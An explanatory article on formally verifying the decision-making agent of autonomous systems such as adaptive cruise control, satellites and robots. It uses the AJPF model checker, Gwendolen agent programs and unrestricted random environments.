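# Model checking the decision-maker of an autonomous system in an unrestricted environment

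## What is this method, and what does a reader need to know to follow it?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that decides for itself what to do and when to do it. Driverless cars, unmanned aircraft and some satellites are examples. In many of these systems, a separate piece of software makes the high-level choices. Computer scientists at the University of Liverpool developed a way to verify that software on its own, which Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and Matt Webster describe in *Verifying autonomous systems* (2013). An automatic tool runs the software against every combination of inputs that the outside world could deliver and checks whether any run breaks a stated rule. The resulting proof covers the choices the software makes given the information it has, but not what then happens on the road or in orbit.

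### A car that decides when to accelerate

In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) give a good small example. They wrote the decision software for a car with adaptive cruise control and ran it in simulation. The car aims for the speed limit, but it must not accelerate unless the gap to the car in front is safe. The driver can overrule the software with the pedals, but the car still will not accelerate into an unsafe gap.

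Such a car has three layers. The bottom layer is the hardware: the engine, the brakes, and the sensors that measure speed and distance. The middle layer, continuous control, handles quantities that change smoothly, such as how hard the car brakes. The top layer, the decision-maker, chooses whether to accelerate, brake or hold speed, and the lower layers carry out its choice. Software between the sensors and the decision-maker, called the abstraction layer, gives the decision-maker four facts instead of the raw measurements. Each fact is either present or absent: `safe`, `at_speed_limit`, `driver_accelerates` and `driver_brakes`.

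A program that reacts to four yes-or-no facts can only be in a limited number of situations, so a computer can check them all. It could not do the same for exact speeds and distances, which can take infinitely many values. *Verifying autonomous systems* therefore uses different methods for each layer: tests in real surroundings for the hardware, mathematical analysis and simulation for the control, and exhaustive logical checking for the decisions.

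It is hard to say how many real systems are built this way. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher had only anecdotal evidence, from conversations with aerospace and automotive engineers. These suggested that such designs were spreading, though the decision-maker often had another name, such as "executive" or "control module".

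### States, runs and counterexamples

A state is the value of every variable in a system at one moment. A run is an endless sequence of states that the system can pass through. If a program stops, its last state repeats.

Fisher and Dennis, in *Verifiable Autonomy*, a set of tutorial slides, use a program with a single variable, x. It starts at 1, 2, 3 or 4, chosen at random. As long as x is not 2, the program adds 1 if x is too small and subtracts 1 if x is too large. That gives four states and four runs:

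- 1, 2, 2, 2, …
- 2, 2, 2, 2, …
- 3, 2, 2, 2, …
- 4, 3, 2, 2, …

Suppose the requirement is that x eventually equals 2. All four runs meet it, so the program does too. Without the instruction that subtracts, a run that starts at 3 would stay at 3 forever, and the program would fail the requirement.

A model checker automates this exercise. It checks every possible run of a finite-state system and either confirms the property or returns a counterexample, which is a run that violates it (here 3, 3, 3, …). In their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis date the founding papers to 1981. They also point out that the counterexample shows the source of the problem, which makes the tool useful for debugging as well as for proof.

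Runs never end, but the program has finitely many states, so every run eventually returns to a state it has already visited, and the tool only has to look for loops. It takes the opposite of the requirement ("x is never 2"), turns that into a small automaton that accepts exactly the runs that violate the requirement, and steps the automaton alongside the program. If the pair can loop forever in a way the automaton accepts, that loop is the counterexample. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, gives the same procedure as the basis of the widely used checkers SPIN and NuSMV.

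A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as x exceeding 4. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as x reaching 2. The tool can stop as soon as it finds a bad state, because that state is enough to refute a safety property. No finite part of a run can refute a liveness property, because the good thing might still happen later, so the counterexample has to contain a loop.

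Temporal logic expresses both requirements with two operators. □ means "at every moment from now on" and ◇ means "now or at some later moment", so the requirements become □(x ≤ 4) and ◇(x = 2). The operators can be nested, and their order matters. □◇p means that p holds infinitely often, while ◇□p means that from some moment on p always holds. A common pattern for reactions is □(p → ◇q), which means that whenever p holds, q holds then or later. Neither operator measures time, so the delay could be a second or a year.

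An engineer usually writes a simplified model of the system, and the tool checks that model. The Liverpool group mostly used program model checking, in which the tool takes the actual program through all its possible executions. This avoids errors caused by a mismatch between the model and the program, but it is slower. Fisher and Dennis say their own checks take minutes or hours, while ordinary model checking takes seconds.

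### Why not one model of the whole car?

Ordinary model checking requires a finite number of states, but a moving car has infinitely many. The established solution is to use a hybrid automaton, which combines discrete states with differential equations. A car's automaton could have one state for braking and another for accelerating. In each state, equations describe how position and speed change, and a condition limits how long the system may stay there. When the system switches states, other conditions determine the variables' starting values in the new state. For each state, the checker computes a region that contains every value the variables can reach.

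Dennis and colleagues found it hard to split the automaton into parts that can be checked separately. The speeds a car can reach while braking depend on the speeds at which it can start braking, which in turn depend on the previous state, and so on. An engineer who changes one decision rule therefore often has to check the whole automaton again.

The approach also scales poorly as decisions get more complicated. The most commonly used class, linear hybrid automata, only allows conditions made of linear inequalities joined by "and". Any choice that involves "or" or "unless" has to be split into a chain of extra states, and the tools handle large numbers of discrete states badly. KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, accepts richer conditions, but its input language is low-level and makes complex decisions cumbersome to write. Many modellers leave the decision process out and allow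 braking or acceleration at any point. The checker can then report dangers that the real decision-maker would have ruled out.

The Liverpool method instead keeps the decision software whole and leaves out the physics, which somebody else then has to analyse. Fisher told MIRI that the two approaches fit together, with the agent work supplying detail about the discrete steps inside a hybrid system. Dennis and colleagues also wanted to state assumptions about the world explicitly, as separate logical statements, because a detailed model carries many of them deep in its code, where even the modellers may overlook them.

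### Reading an agent program

The decision-makers in the main studies are rational agents, which are programs with explicit reasons for their choices. They follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) defines beliefs as the agent's knowledge about itself and its environment, desires as its long-term goals, and intentions as the goals it is currently pursuing. These terms come from psychology, but here they refer to data structures. A belief, for example, is a stored entry that can be wrong.

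The cruise-control agent is written in Gwendolen, a BDI language made for programs that need verification. A Gwendolen programmer mostly writes plans, and every plan has the form `trigger : guard ← body`. One of the car's plans, slightly shortened, is:

`+!at_speed_limit : {B can_accelerate} ← perf(accelerate), wait`

The trigger, `+!at_speed_limit`, occurs when the agent acquires the goal of driving at the speed limit. The guard, in braces, is what the agent must believe for the plan to apply. In the body, the agent sends the command to accelerate down to the lower layers and then waits a while. If the car is still below the limit after that, the goal remains and the agent picks a plan for it again. A separate rule makes `can_accelerate` true when the agent believes `safe` and does not believe that the driver is pressing either pedal.

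Another plan reacts to the loss of a belief (the sign ~ means "not"):

`-safe : {~B driver_brakes, ~B safe} ← perf(brake)`

The agent brakes when it loses the belief `safe` and the driver is not already braking. The program repeats a cycle in which the agent takes in new facts and messages, selects an intention and a plan, and carries out the next steps.

Only one other plan can make this car accelerate, the one for the driver's pedal, and its guard also requires `safe`, so a careful reader could verify this agent by eye. That stops working with larger agents, where one plan can pause halfway while another changes the beliefs that the paused plan relied on. *Verifying autonomous systems* describes a satellite agent that could try to move to two locations at once if a new order arrived during a repair. A failed verification revealed the bug. Fisher told MIRI that the rules stay fairly readable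 as their number grows but the proof machinery does not scale as well, and that the intention is to keep the agent as small as possible.

The decision-maker can be very small. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) gives a nuclear inspection robot a safety agent whose only plan is to stop the robot and add the belief `stopped` when it acquires the belief `too_close`.

### Writing down what the agent must do

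Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) is the model checker for Gwendolen programs. Its property language includes □ and ◇, along with operators that refer to an agent's internal state. The subscript on each of these operators identifies the agent.

| Operator | True when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| B | the statement follows from the agent's current beliefs | B<sub>car</sub> safe: the agent believes the gap is safe |
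| G | the statement is among the agent's goals | G<sub>car</sub> at_speed_limit: the agent has the goal of driving at the limit |
| I | the statement is a goal and the agent has selected a plan for it | I<sub>car</sub> at_speed_limit: the agent is now pursuing that goal |
| A | the last action that changed the environment was this one, by this agent | A<sub>car</sub> accelerate: the agent has just accelerated |

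The rule for the car is then a safety property, and Dennis and colleagues proved it with AJPF:

□(A<sub>car</sub> accelerate → B<sub>car</sub> safe)

Whenever the agent accelerates, it believes that the car is a safe distance from the one in front. For the inspection robot, Benjumea and colleagues proved a liveness property, □(B too_close → ◇B stopped). They originally required the robot to stop immediately once it detected an obstacle within 5 cm, but AJPF cannot express explicit time limits, so they replaced "immediately" with "eventually". A robot that took a minute to stop would still satisfy the formula.

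### The steps of the method

*Verifying autonomous systems* gives the method in four steps:

1. Model the agent's behaviour and describe its interface, meaning what can come in and what can go out.
2. Model check the agent in an unrestricted environment, one that may deliver any combination of inputs, and so establish some property of the agent.
3. Where necessary, add logical statements about the environment, and use them to derive properties of the larger system.
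4. If the agent changes, revise step 1. If the environment turns out to be better understood, revise step 3.

The later paper by Dennis and colleagues adds a fifth step for systems with several agents: check each agent separately, then combine the results by deduction.

For the car, step 1 gives the four input facts and the commands to accelerate, brake and hold speed. In step 2 the checker lets the four facts appear and disappear in any combination, including ones that make little physical sense, such as a driver who brakes and accelerates at the same time. The property about acceleration holds in every case, but it doesn't cover the actual gaps between cars. Step 3 makes that link by adding the statement that `safe` reaches the agent only when the gap really is safe, which needs its own justification. Sarah Loos, André Platzer and Ligia Nistor had already worked out how large that gap must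 be, and had proved in KeYmaera that cars which respect it do not collide.

The separation is useful in step 4. If the manufacturer fits a better distance sensor that delivers the same four facts, the model-checking result still holds, and only the statement about `safe` needs new support. If a programmer rewrites one of the plans, the checker has to run again, but nobody has to redo the analysis of stopping distances.

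## How is a decision-maker described by its inputs and outputs?

Before a model checker can run the decision-maker on its own, an engineer has to decide where the decision-maker ends and what crosses its boundary. The engineer describes this with three lists: the percepts (facts that can arrive from the sensing side), the messages other agents can send, and the actions the agent can request. Everything outside the agent program counts as environment. For the car, that means the road, the driver and the other traffic, but also the car's own sensors, brakes and engine controller.

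Software can also be part of the environment. Dennis and colleagues verified satellites that fly in formation, each with a component that calculates routes. The agent requests a route to its assigned position from this component and receives the answer as a percept. The description lists that answer alongside facts from the sensors, with no guarantee that it will ever arrive.

### From readings to facts

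Like the car, the satellite has an abstraction layer between its sensors and its agent. Dennis and colleagues contrast the sensor readings, such as "thruster fuel pressure is 65.3", with the facts the agent receives, such as "a thruster is broken".

On the satellite, the layer receives five numbers for each thruster: the pressure in each of two incoming fuel lines, the output pressure, the current and the voltage. It uses only the output pressure to decide whether the thruster is broken. If the output pressure is below 1, the layer adds the fact `broken` for that thruster, and if it later rises above 1, the layer removes the fact. Readings of 2, 65.3 and 400 therefore all produce no `broken` fact. At exactly 1 neither rule applies, so the layer neither adds nor removes the fact.

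The list of inputs needs only one entry for the pressure, however many values the pressure can take. The layer treats location the same way. It calculates the satellite's distance from its assigned position and reduces it to one fact, `close_to`, which is present if the distance is small enough.

Commands pass through the layer in the opposite direction. When the agent requests a change of fuel line, the layer sets the valves, records which line the thruster now uses, waits, and removes the fact `broken`. If the output pressure is still too low, the layer adds the fact again.

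In a later keynote paper, also titled *Verifying autonomous systems*, Dennis argues that an agent can do a lot with such crude information. Agents of this type rarely, if ever, base a choice on the exact value of a sensor. When a choice depends on a value crossing a threshold, another part of the system detects the crossing and sends the agent a yes-or-no alert.

The designer still has to choose the threshold, and the agent can't distinguish between values on the same side of it. Dennis and colleagues also wrote a version of the car that can change lanes. Its abstraction layer reports a car ahead once the distance drops below 200 yards. The agent receives the same fact whether that car is 190 yards ahead or 20, so no plan for overtaking can treat the two cases differently.

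### Finding every input

Dennis and colleagues identify the percepts from the code of the abstraction layer. In their variant of Gwendolen, one instruction adds a fact to the set that the layer shares with the agent, and another removes one. Percepts cannot enter the set any other way, so searching the code for these two instructions finds every percept.

For the satellite, the search gives four kinds of fact: it is close to a position, a thruster is broken, a thruster is using a particular fuel line, and a route to a position is available. Each kind has parameters, such as which thruster or which position, and the checker needs a finite set of values for each parameter. Most of these values come from the satellite's design. There are three thrusters (x, y and z), two fuel lines for each, and eight names for positions in a formation, such as `middle`, `topleft` and `none`.

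Route names are harder to handle because the route component generates them as it runs, so they can't be listed in advance. Dennis and colleagues replaced them all with a single placeholder, `plan`. This works because the agent only stores the name and later passes it back with the command to follow that route. No guard depends on the name, so the program takes the same steps whatever the name is, and a problem that occurs with a real name also occurs with the placeholder. This would no longer hold if a programmer added a plan that compared two route names, for instance to check whether a new route differs from the old one.

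With the placeholder, the four kinds of fact expand into 25 separate facts, not counting a thruster parameter that the examples never use. This list is finite, but each fact can be present or absent, so there are more than 33 million combinations. Most of the satellite experiments used a shorter list.

Messages have to be found differently, because they go directly from one agent to another without passing through the abstraction layer. The leader of the satellite formation is a purely software agent that assigns positions to four satellites and has no sensors. To find its inputs, Dennis and colleagues looked for the send instruction in the satellites' code. Each satellite can tell the leader either that it is holding its position or that it has given up because of a thruster failure, which makes eight possible messages in total. The leader can send a satellite the formation to adopt, the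 position to take in it, or an order to abandon the formation.

In *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024* (Dennis, 2024), the manual for the toolkit that includes AJPF, the engineer instead goes through the agent program and notes every percept and message that affects it. Doing both searches and comparing the results is worthwhile. If the layer sends a fact that appears in none of the agent's plans or rules, leaving it out normally doesn't change the agent's choices. But if a plan depends on a fact that the layer never sends, there is probably a mistake, perhaps only a misspelling.

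### The cruise-control agent in full

The single-lane car has four percepts and receives no messages. The code of its abstraction layer determines when each percept comes and goes:

| Input | The layer adds it when | The layer removes it when |
|---|---|---|
| `safe` | a separate calculation finds the gap safe | the calculation no longer finds it safe |
| `at_speed_limit` | the speed rises above the limit | the speed falls below the limit |
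| `driver_accelerates` | the driver presses the accelerator | the driver releases it |
| `driver_brakes` | the driver presses the brake | the driver releases it |

The agent chooses one of three actions (accelerate, brake or maintain speed) but does not specify how hard to accelerate or brake. If the driver is pressing the corresponding pedal, the layer uses the driver's value. Otherwise, the simulation picks a value at random. The layer turns "maintain speed" into an acceleration of zero.

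A belief that the agent works out for itself, such as `can_accelerate`, is not an input. *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) uses a later version of the agent with the same four inputs and two more beliefs, `accelerating` and `braking`. The agent adds and removes these itself as it issues commands, so they are not inputs either. They record its last command, which may differ from what the car is doing.

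The original program has seven plans. Two of them appeared earlier: the agent accelerates towards the speed limit when it can, and it brakes when the gap stops being safe. In plain words, the other five are:

- If the agent wants to reach the speed limit but cannot accelerate, it waits until it can.
- When the car reaches the limit, the agent maintains speed, provided that the gap is safe and the driver is not pressing a pedal.
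- When the speed drops below the limit again, the agent takes up its goal again.
- When the driver presses the accelerator, the agent accelerates, but only if the gap is safe and the driver is not also braking.
- When the driver presses the brake, the agent brakes.

The plan for the brake pedal has no further conditions, so if the driver presses both pedals, the car brakes.

To see the plans work together, suppose that the limit is 70 mph and the driver leaves the pedals alone:

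| What happens on the road | Facts present | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| The car is travelling at 50 mph with a safe gap | `safe` | accelerates |
| The speed passes 70 mph | `safe`, `at_speed_limit` | maintains speed |
| The car in front slows down and the gap becomes unsafe | `at_speed_limit` | brakes |
| The speed falls below 70 mph, but the gap is still unsafe | none | takes up its goal again and waits |
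| The gap becomes safe | `safe` | accelerates |

The agent has no access to the speed itself. It has the same facts at 71 mph and at 120 mph, and as long as the gap stays safe, none of its plans would slow the car down without the driver's help. The abstraction layer adds `at_speed_limit` only once the car has gone over the limit, and the agent responds by holding the speed constant. Taken literally, the code keeps the car slightly above the limit. This hardly matters in a simulation, but a model checker that runs only the agent could never detect it, because the abstraction layer compares the speed with the limit. The checker works with the name `at_speed_limit`, which would be the same even if the layer used the wrong number for the limit.

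### When the list is wrong

The checker tries every combination of the inputs on the list, but no inputs that are missing from it. Suppose a programmer forgets to require `safe` in the plan for the accelerator pedal, so the car can accelerate into an unsafe gap whenever the driver asks. If the list includes `driver_accelerates`, the checker finds the error and returns a counterexample. If the list omits it, that plan never runs, and the checker reports that the car accelerates only when it believes the gap is safe. That result is correct only for the environment the engineer described, in which the driver never uses the accelerator pedal.

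Such an omission is easy to make. In Dennis's manual, the engineer writes a short Java method that generates the percepts by randomly choosing whether to include each fact. Leaving out a fact means leaving out a few lines, and the program still runs without them.

Some properties even become easier to prove when an input is missing from the list. For a simpler cruise control, the manual checks that if the car accelerates, then either it eventually maintains its speed or it never believes that it has reached the speed limit. Without `at_speed_limit` on the list, the car can never acquire that belief, so the second alternative is always true and the property holds even for a program that never makes the car maintain its speed. An engineer can guard against this by checking that each input can reach the agent. To do so, the engineer asks the checker to prove that the agent never acquires a given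 belief, and expects a counterexample.

Dennis and colleagues left some inputs out on purpose. Their search for send instructions finds only the messages that known agents can send, so it misses messages from unknown agents and messages corrupted on the way. They also say they did not consider malicious agents sending conflicting messages. This restriction may be reasonable for four satellites under one operator, but it would be much harder to defend for cars that take messages from any other vehicle on the road.

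In the original studies, people did all of this listing by hand, although the group already thought that much of it could be automated and that this would help avoid overlooked inputs. Searching the abstraction layer for instructions looks easy to automate because it is little more than a text search. But in the July 2024 manual, the engineer still has to identify the percepts and messages and then write the methods that generate them.

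Ferrando and colleagues later designed a small language in which an engineer states assumptions about the environment, such as that the driver never presses both pedals at once. A compiler translates these statements into a formal specification, from which their tools generate the environment for the model checker. The engineer no longer has to program the environment in Java, but somebody still has to know which facts exist to write the statements.

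Other researchers have checked the boundary itself with separate tools. *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (2020) describes a simulated Mars rover study that uses AJPF to check the agent and a second tool, Dafny, to check the agent's interface with its environment. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, which passes the required proofs to an automatic theorem prover. The Dafny model mainly covers how the agent decides in response to its input. AJPF can only check agent programs, so the study uses a third formalism, Communicating Sequential Processes, for the software that carries out the agent's commands. Otherwise, a mistake in how the agent and this software work together could go unnoticed, even with a correct proof about the agent.

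## How does a model checker run the agent against an environment that can do anything?

Once the list of inputs is complete, the engineer replaces the road, the driver and the sensors with a small program that picks inputs at random. The model checker runs the agent together with this program and, at each random pick, tries every possible input instead of just one.

Dennis's keynote, *Verifying autonomous systems*, illustrates the idea with a robot that has only two inputs, `obstacle` and `path`. One plan stops the robot if there is an obstacle, and the other makes it follow the path if there is one. The requirement is that the robot tries to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle. The checker runs all four combinations of the inputs. If the programmer gave the path plan priority, the robot behaves correctly in three cases and fails when an obstacle and a path appear together. Dennis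 says the method typically finds errors like this, where the programmer has not properly specified what should happen when several events coincide.

### Turning a random choice into branches

The cruise-control agent's four inputs give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible sets, from the empty set to the set with all four facts. Whenever new inputs are due, three things happen:

1. The old facts disappear.
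2. The environment program draws a random whole number from 1 to 16.
3. It supplies the set of facts with that number.

In the Java code that Ferrando and colleagues generate, the third step is a list of `if` statements, one for each set.

When the program draws a number, the model checker saves the program's complete state, returns 1 and lets the program continue. After exploring everything that can follow, it restores the saved state and returns 2, and so on up to 16. It doesn't use probabilities, so it explores a set of inputs that would turn up once in a million journeys as thoroughly as one that turns up every minute.

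The number of paths grows from 256 after two draws to 65,536 after four, and the car could keep driving forever. The search still ends because the checker stores every state it reaches. A state includes the agent's beliefs, goals and half-finished plans, as well as the current inputs. When a path reaches a stored state, the checker goes no further, since anything that could follow is already part of the search. It then backs up to the last draw with an untried number.

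Dennis's manual prints the log of such a search for a small program with two agents, one holding a block and the other a flag. Here most of the branching comes from the choice of which agent runs next. At one point the search goes from state 5 to states 6 and 7, backs up to state 4 and continues to a new state, 8. From there it reaches state 6 again and turns back. The whole search finds 31 different states and reaches an already stored state 32 times.

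This only works if the program has finitely many states. An agent that counted how many times it had braked would enter a new state each time, so the search would never finish. The manual advises watching the depth of the search and considering stopping it if the depth keeps growing for no apparent reason.

### The environment as an automaton

The environment program corresponds to an automaton with one state for each set of inputs and a transition from every state to every state, including itself. For the car, that makes 16 states and 16 × 16 = 256 transitions. Nobody has to write this automaton out, because the program produces the transitions as needed during the search.

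Since the old facts disappear before each draw, the next set of inputs doesn't depend on the previous set or on what the agent has just done. For example, the car can reach the speed limit after braking, or no longer be at the limit after accelerating. The 256 transitions also include ordinary outcomes, so, as Dennis and colleagues point out, the checker covers cases where an action has its expected result as well as cases where it does not.

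Checking each of the 16 sets once would not be enough, because the agent also reacts to changes between sets. For example, if the first set it receives is empty, it waits, because the gap is not safe and it has no plan that makes it brake in this situation. If it receives the empty set right after a set that contained `safe`, it brakes, because it has just lost that belief.

Each additional input doubles the number of states and quadruples the number of transitions. With the satellite's full list of 25 facts, the automaton would have more than a quadrillion transitions.

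### When the inputs can change

An agent goes through many small reasoning steps between one command and the next. Dennis and colleagues assume that only actions take time, so the environment draws new inputs only when the agent acts (requesting a calculation counts as an action). In the version Ferrando and colleagues describe, the environment also draws new inputs when the agent goes to sleep (has nothing to do until something changes). Otherwise, a car waiting for a safe gap would wait forever, because it takes no action while it waits.

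The agent still reads its inputs in every reasoning cycle, but it gets the same facts until the next draw. This makes the search much smaller. If an agent needed five cycles for each command, a draw in every cycle would produce 16<sup>5</sup>, or more than a million, input histories per command, instead of the 16 produced by a single draw.

The drawback is that the environment can supply any combination of inputs, but only at certain moments. This could matter for the later version of the cruise-control agent, whose plan for accelerating checks that the gap is safe, updates two beliefs, and only then sends the command to accelerate. The agent carries out one instruction per cycle and reads its inputs again before the next, but it does not repeat the check. On the road, the gap could become unsafe after the check, and the agent could still send the command. During model checking, this can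 happen only if another of the agent's plans acts in the meantime and so triggers a draw.

### Running the property alongside the agent

The checker works with the opposite of the property. For the car's rule, □(A<sub>car</sub> accelerate → B<sub>car</sub> safe), the opposite is:

◇(A<sub>car</sub> accelerate ∧ ¬B<sub>car</sub> safe)

At some moment, the last action is `accelerate` and the agent does not believe `safe`. (The sign ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".) An automaton with two states is enough to detect this. It starts in a state labelled "no violation yet" and stays there until such a moment occurs. Then it moves to "violated" and stays there permanently.

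This is a Büchi automaton, which reads infinite runs. Some of its states are marked as accepting, and it accepts a run that takes it through one of them infinitely often. Here "violated" is the only accepting state. The automaton can never leave that state, so it accepts exactly the runs that contain at least one violation.

The checker combines the program and the automaton by searching through pairs of states, one from each. Whenever the program moves to a new state, the automaton reads which statements about beliefs and actions are true there and moves too. AJPF builds these pairs during the search, so it never has to construct any that no run can reach.

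A liveness property can fail even if no single state violates it. Suppose the agent must eventually believe it has reached the speed limit. The negation is that it never believes this, which an automaton with a single accepting state can track for as long as it holds. The unrestricted environment can supply the empty set at every draw. The agent then waits, sleeps, receives the empty set again and returns to an earlier state. The checker has found a loop that the automaton accepts, so the requirement fails. An engineer who wants to prove the requirement has to assume something about the environment.

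If the agent does come to believe that it has reached the limit, the requirement is met whatever happens later in that run. AJPF then abandons the branch to save work and prints "Always True from Now On" in its log.

### Checking the cruise-control agent

The car starts with the goal of reaching the speed limit and with no beliefs about the road or the pedals. Following the seven plans by hand gives its first command for each of the 16 possible first draws:

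| First set of inputs | Number of sets | First command |
|---|---|---|
| any set with `driver_brakes` | 8 | brake |
| `safe` and `driver_accelerates`, with or without `at_speed_limit` | 2 | accelerate |
| `safe` alone | 1 | accelerate |
| `safe` and `at_speed_limit` | 1 | maintain speed |
| any set with neither `safe` nor `driver_brakes` | 4 | none, the agent waits |

The agent accelerates in three cases, and `safe` is present in all three. After each command or sleep, the environment draws again, and the search continues with the agent's current beliefs and goals.

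The property also holds for these later draws, because both plans that accelerate the car require `safe`. In this original version of the program, the command to accelerate is also the first instruction in each plan. The agent runs a plan's first instruction in the same cycle it selects the plan, so no new inputs can arrive between the check for `safe` and the command.

Now suppose that a programmer deletes `safe` from the rule for `can_accelerate`. The agent then believes it can accelerate whenever it does not believe that the driver is pressing a pedal. The checker finds this run:

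| Moment | Inputs | What the agent does | Property automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | has the goal of reaching the speed limit | no violation yet |
| Reasoning | none | concludes that it can accelerate and selects the plan | no violation yet |
| Action | none | accelerates without believing `safe` | violated |
| After the next draw | none again | still does not believe `safe` | violated |

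The empty set describes an ordinary situation on the road, in which the car is below the speed limit, the driver's feet are off the pedals, and the car in front is too close. The agent has no belief about either pedal, and Gwendolen treats a missing belief as "does not believe", so the weakened rule applies. Of the 16 possible first draws, only this one leads directly to the error.

An engineer can replay a counterexample outside the model checker. AJPF can record the random choices along each path as a list of numbers. The engineer copies the list for the failing path into a file and runs the program normally, and the program makes the same choices. This works only if the environment draws its random numbers with AJPF's own method. The manual warns against using Java's standard random number generator, because its choices would be missing from the record.

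### What "accelerates" means after the inputs have changed

The operator A refers to the agent's last action, which may be some way in the past. For example, the correct agent might receive `safe` on the first draw and the empty set on the second. It accelerates while it believes the gap is safe, then reads the new inputs, loses that belief and prepares to brake. Until it sends the brake command, its last action is still `accelerate`, but it no longer believes `safe`. Taken literally, the formula is false at that moment, although the agent has done nothing wrong.

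The sensible reading is that the agent must believe the gap is safe at the moment it tells the car to accelerate. Its beliefs after the next draw don't affect whether that command was justified. Checking the formula against those later beliefs can also hide a mistake. If the faulty agent accelerates on an empty set and the next draw contains `safe`, the formula becomes true again as soon as the agent reads the new inputs. The counterexample above avoids this ambiguity because `safe` is absent throughout.

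An engineer therefore has to know when the tool evaluates the formula. By default, AJPF evaluates it every time the agent advances its reasoning cycle. A setting restricts evaluation to the points where the search can branch, which produces fewer states but can skip the moment of interest. The 2024 manual also includes an operator for an action that the agent intends to take. The property "whenever the agent intends to accelerate, it believes `safe`" concerns the time before the command, so an old action cannot affect the result. Checking this property requires the default setting, because with fewer evaluations the agent may have carried out the action before AJPF checks for the intention.

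### The tools

AJPF is built on Java PathFinder (JPF), NASA's model checker for Java programs. Java programs run on a virtual machine, a program that executes the compiled code. JPF has a special virtual machine that can save a program's state, return to it later and continue with a different choice.

Because a Gwendolen agent is not itself a Java program, JPF runs an interpreter, written in Java, that reads the agent's plans and carries them out. The interpreter is based on the Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL), a toolkit for implementing agent programming languages. AJPF adds its property language to JPF. The complete package, which includes the toolkit, the checker and several agent languages, is called MCAPL (Model-Checking Agent Programming Languages).

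Because the checker executes the real interpreter on the real plans, it includes details that a modeller might leave out, such as the order in which the agent takes up its intentions. But each step of the agent takes many Java instructions. One example in the manual, with two rescue robots, has 2,055 states, and JPF executed almost 117 million Java instructions to explore them, or about 57,000 per state. To speed up checking, the MCAPL Project's *mcapl/mcapl* repository includes alternative versions of some methods that do part of the work outside JPF's slower virtual machine.

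Another drawback is that JPF can check only Java. Real robots usually combine components written in several languages, connected by software such as the Robot Operating System. An engineer can't simply include these components in the check, which is one reason the environment has to be a separate Java program. The tool therefore checks the actual code of the agent and its interpreter, but not the code that connects them to the robot.

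AJPF can also explore the program and export the resulting states and transitions to SPIN, a conventional model checker, which then checks the property. SPIN has faster algorithms and can handle some properties that AJPF cannot. But Dennis reports that the translation often uses up the time saved, because exploring the program is the slow part. AJPF can similarly export to the model checker PRISM to check properties that involve probabilities.

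Dennis and colleagues say the method would also work with general checkers for agent systems, such as MCMAS or MCK. The engineer would then have to write a separate model of the agent.

MCAPL was still available in 2025 and 2026, though new releases were infrequent. In October 2025, the newest archived version of *The MCAPL Framework* (2024) dated from July 2024, and its status was "Active". In April 2026, the project's repository still invited bug reports and contributions. Researchers were also still using AJPF for new systems, such as the nuclear inspection robot from 2025. The 2024 release needs Java 8, which dates from 2014, because the bundled copy of JPF does not work with later versions of Java.

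## Which results carry over to the real environment, and which do not?

The environment in the model checker draws its inputs at random and follows no physics, so it does not resemble any real road. A proof about the agent in this environment can still apply to a real car if the property concerns every run and the random draws cover every input the agent could receive on the road.

### Why a proof about every run carries over

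Record each run as the sequence of the agent's inputs, beliefs, goals and actions, and leave out everything else, such as the car's actual speed. Let C be the set of runs that the checker covers and R the set of runs that the agent can go through in real use. The argument has two premises:

1. Every run in R is also in C.
2. Every run in C has the property φ.

By the first premise, every real run (every run in R) is in C, so by the second premise it has the property φ.

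The checker establishes the second premise, but the first depends on the environment program. Suppose that on a short journey the car receives `safe`, then `safe` and `at_speed_limit` together, then `at_speed_limit` alone. The environment program can draw any of the 16 sets each time, so this is one of the 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 sequences of three sets it can produce. The checker runs the same agent program as the car, so the agent takes the same steps when it receives the same inputs. If something else affects those steps, such as which of two agents runs first, the checker tries every option. The real run is therefore in C.

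The argument requires only an over-approximation, a model that allows every real behaviour and possibly more, so C and R need not be equal. Many of the other 4,095 sequences could never occur on a road, but these extra runs only make the property harder to prove.

Software engineers use the same idea to check unfinished programs. Developers often test one part of a program before the rest exists, using temporary code called a test harness, as Bandera's project page *Filter Based Analysis Papers* (Kansas State University) explains. A model checker needs a similar harness. *Filter-based Model Checking of Partial Systems* (Dwyer and Pasareanu) describes how to build finite models of such partly defined programs. *Assume-Guarantee Model Checking of Software* (Păsăreanu, Dwyer and Huth) uses a "universal environment", which can call the part's operations in any order. If a property of every run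 holds there, it also holds in any larger system that contains the part. The unrestricted environment does the same for an agent, with facts and messages in place of calls.

The argument also holds only if the agent cannot refuse an input. If the model allowed the agent to block a fact, the runs with that fact would be missing from C, but the real sensor would still send it. Lynch and Tuttle (1988), in *An Introduction to Input/Output Automata*, made it a basic rule of their theory of interacting components that every input is possible in every state. In one of their examples, a customer at a candy machine with two buttons can press the second button before the first bar has arrived, so the model has to include what happens then (the machine forgets the first press). The designer cannot block awkward inputs, but can choose to guarantee correct behaviour only as long as the environment behaves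 correctly, and leave open what happens otherwise.

A Gwendolen agent also has to accept whatever facts arrive. If none of its plans applies to a fact, the agent does nothing about it, but the run continues and the model checker still checks that run.

### "The robot can find a survivor"

Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent for a robot that searches a collapsed building, which they modelled as a three-by-three grid. At each draw, the environment program reports to the robot either that it sees a person or that it does not. In some runs the robot sees a person, so the statement "the robot can find a survivor" is true in the model. If a real building has no survivors and the robot's sensor works, the statement is false. The transfer argument doesn't cover this statement, because the statement requires only one suitable run in C, and that run may not be in R.

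A statement about every run doesn't have this problem. For example, Dennis and colleagues proved that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has visited every square, and this also holds in an empty building.

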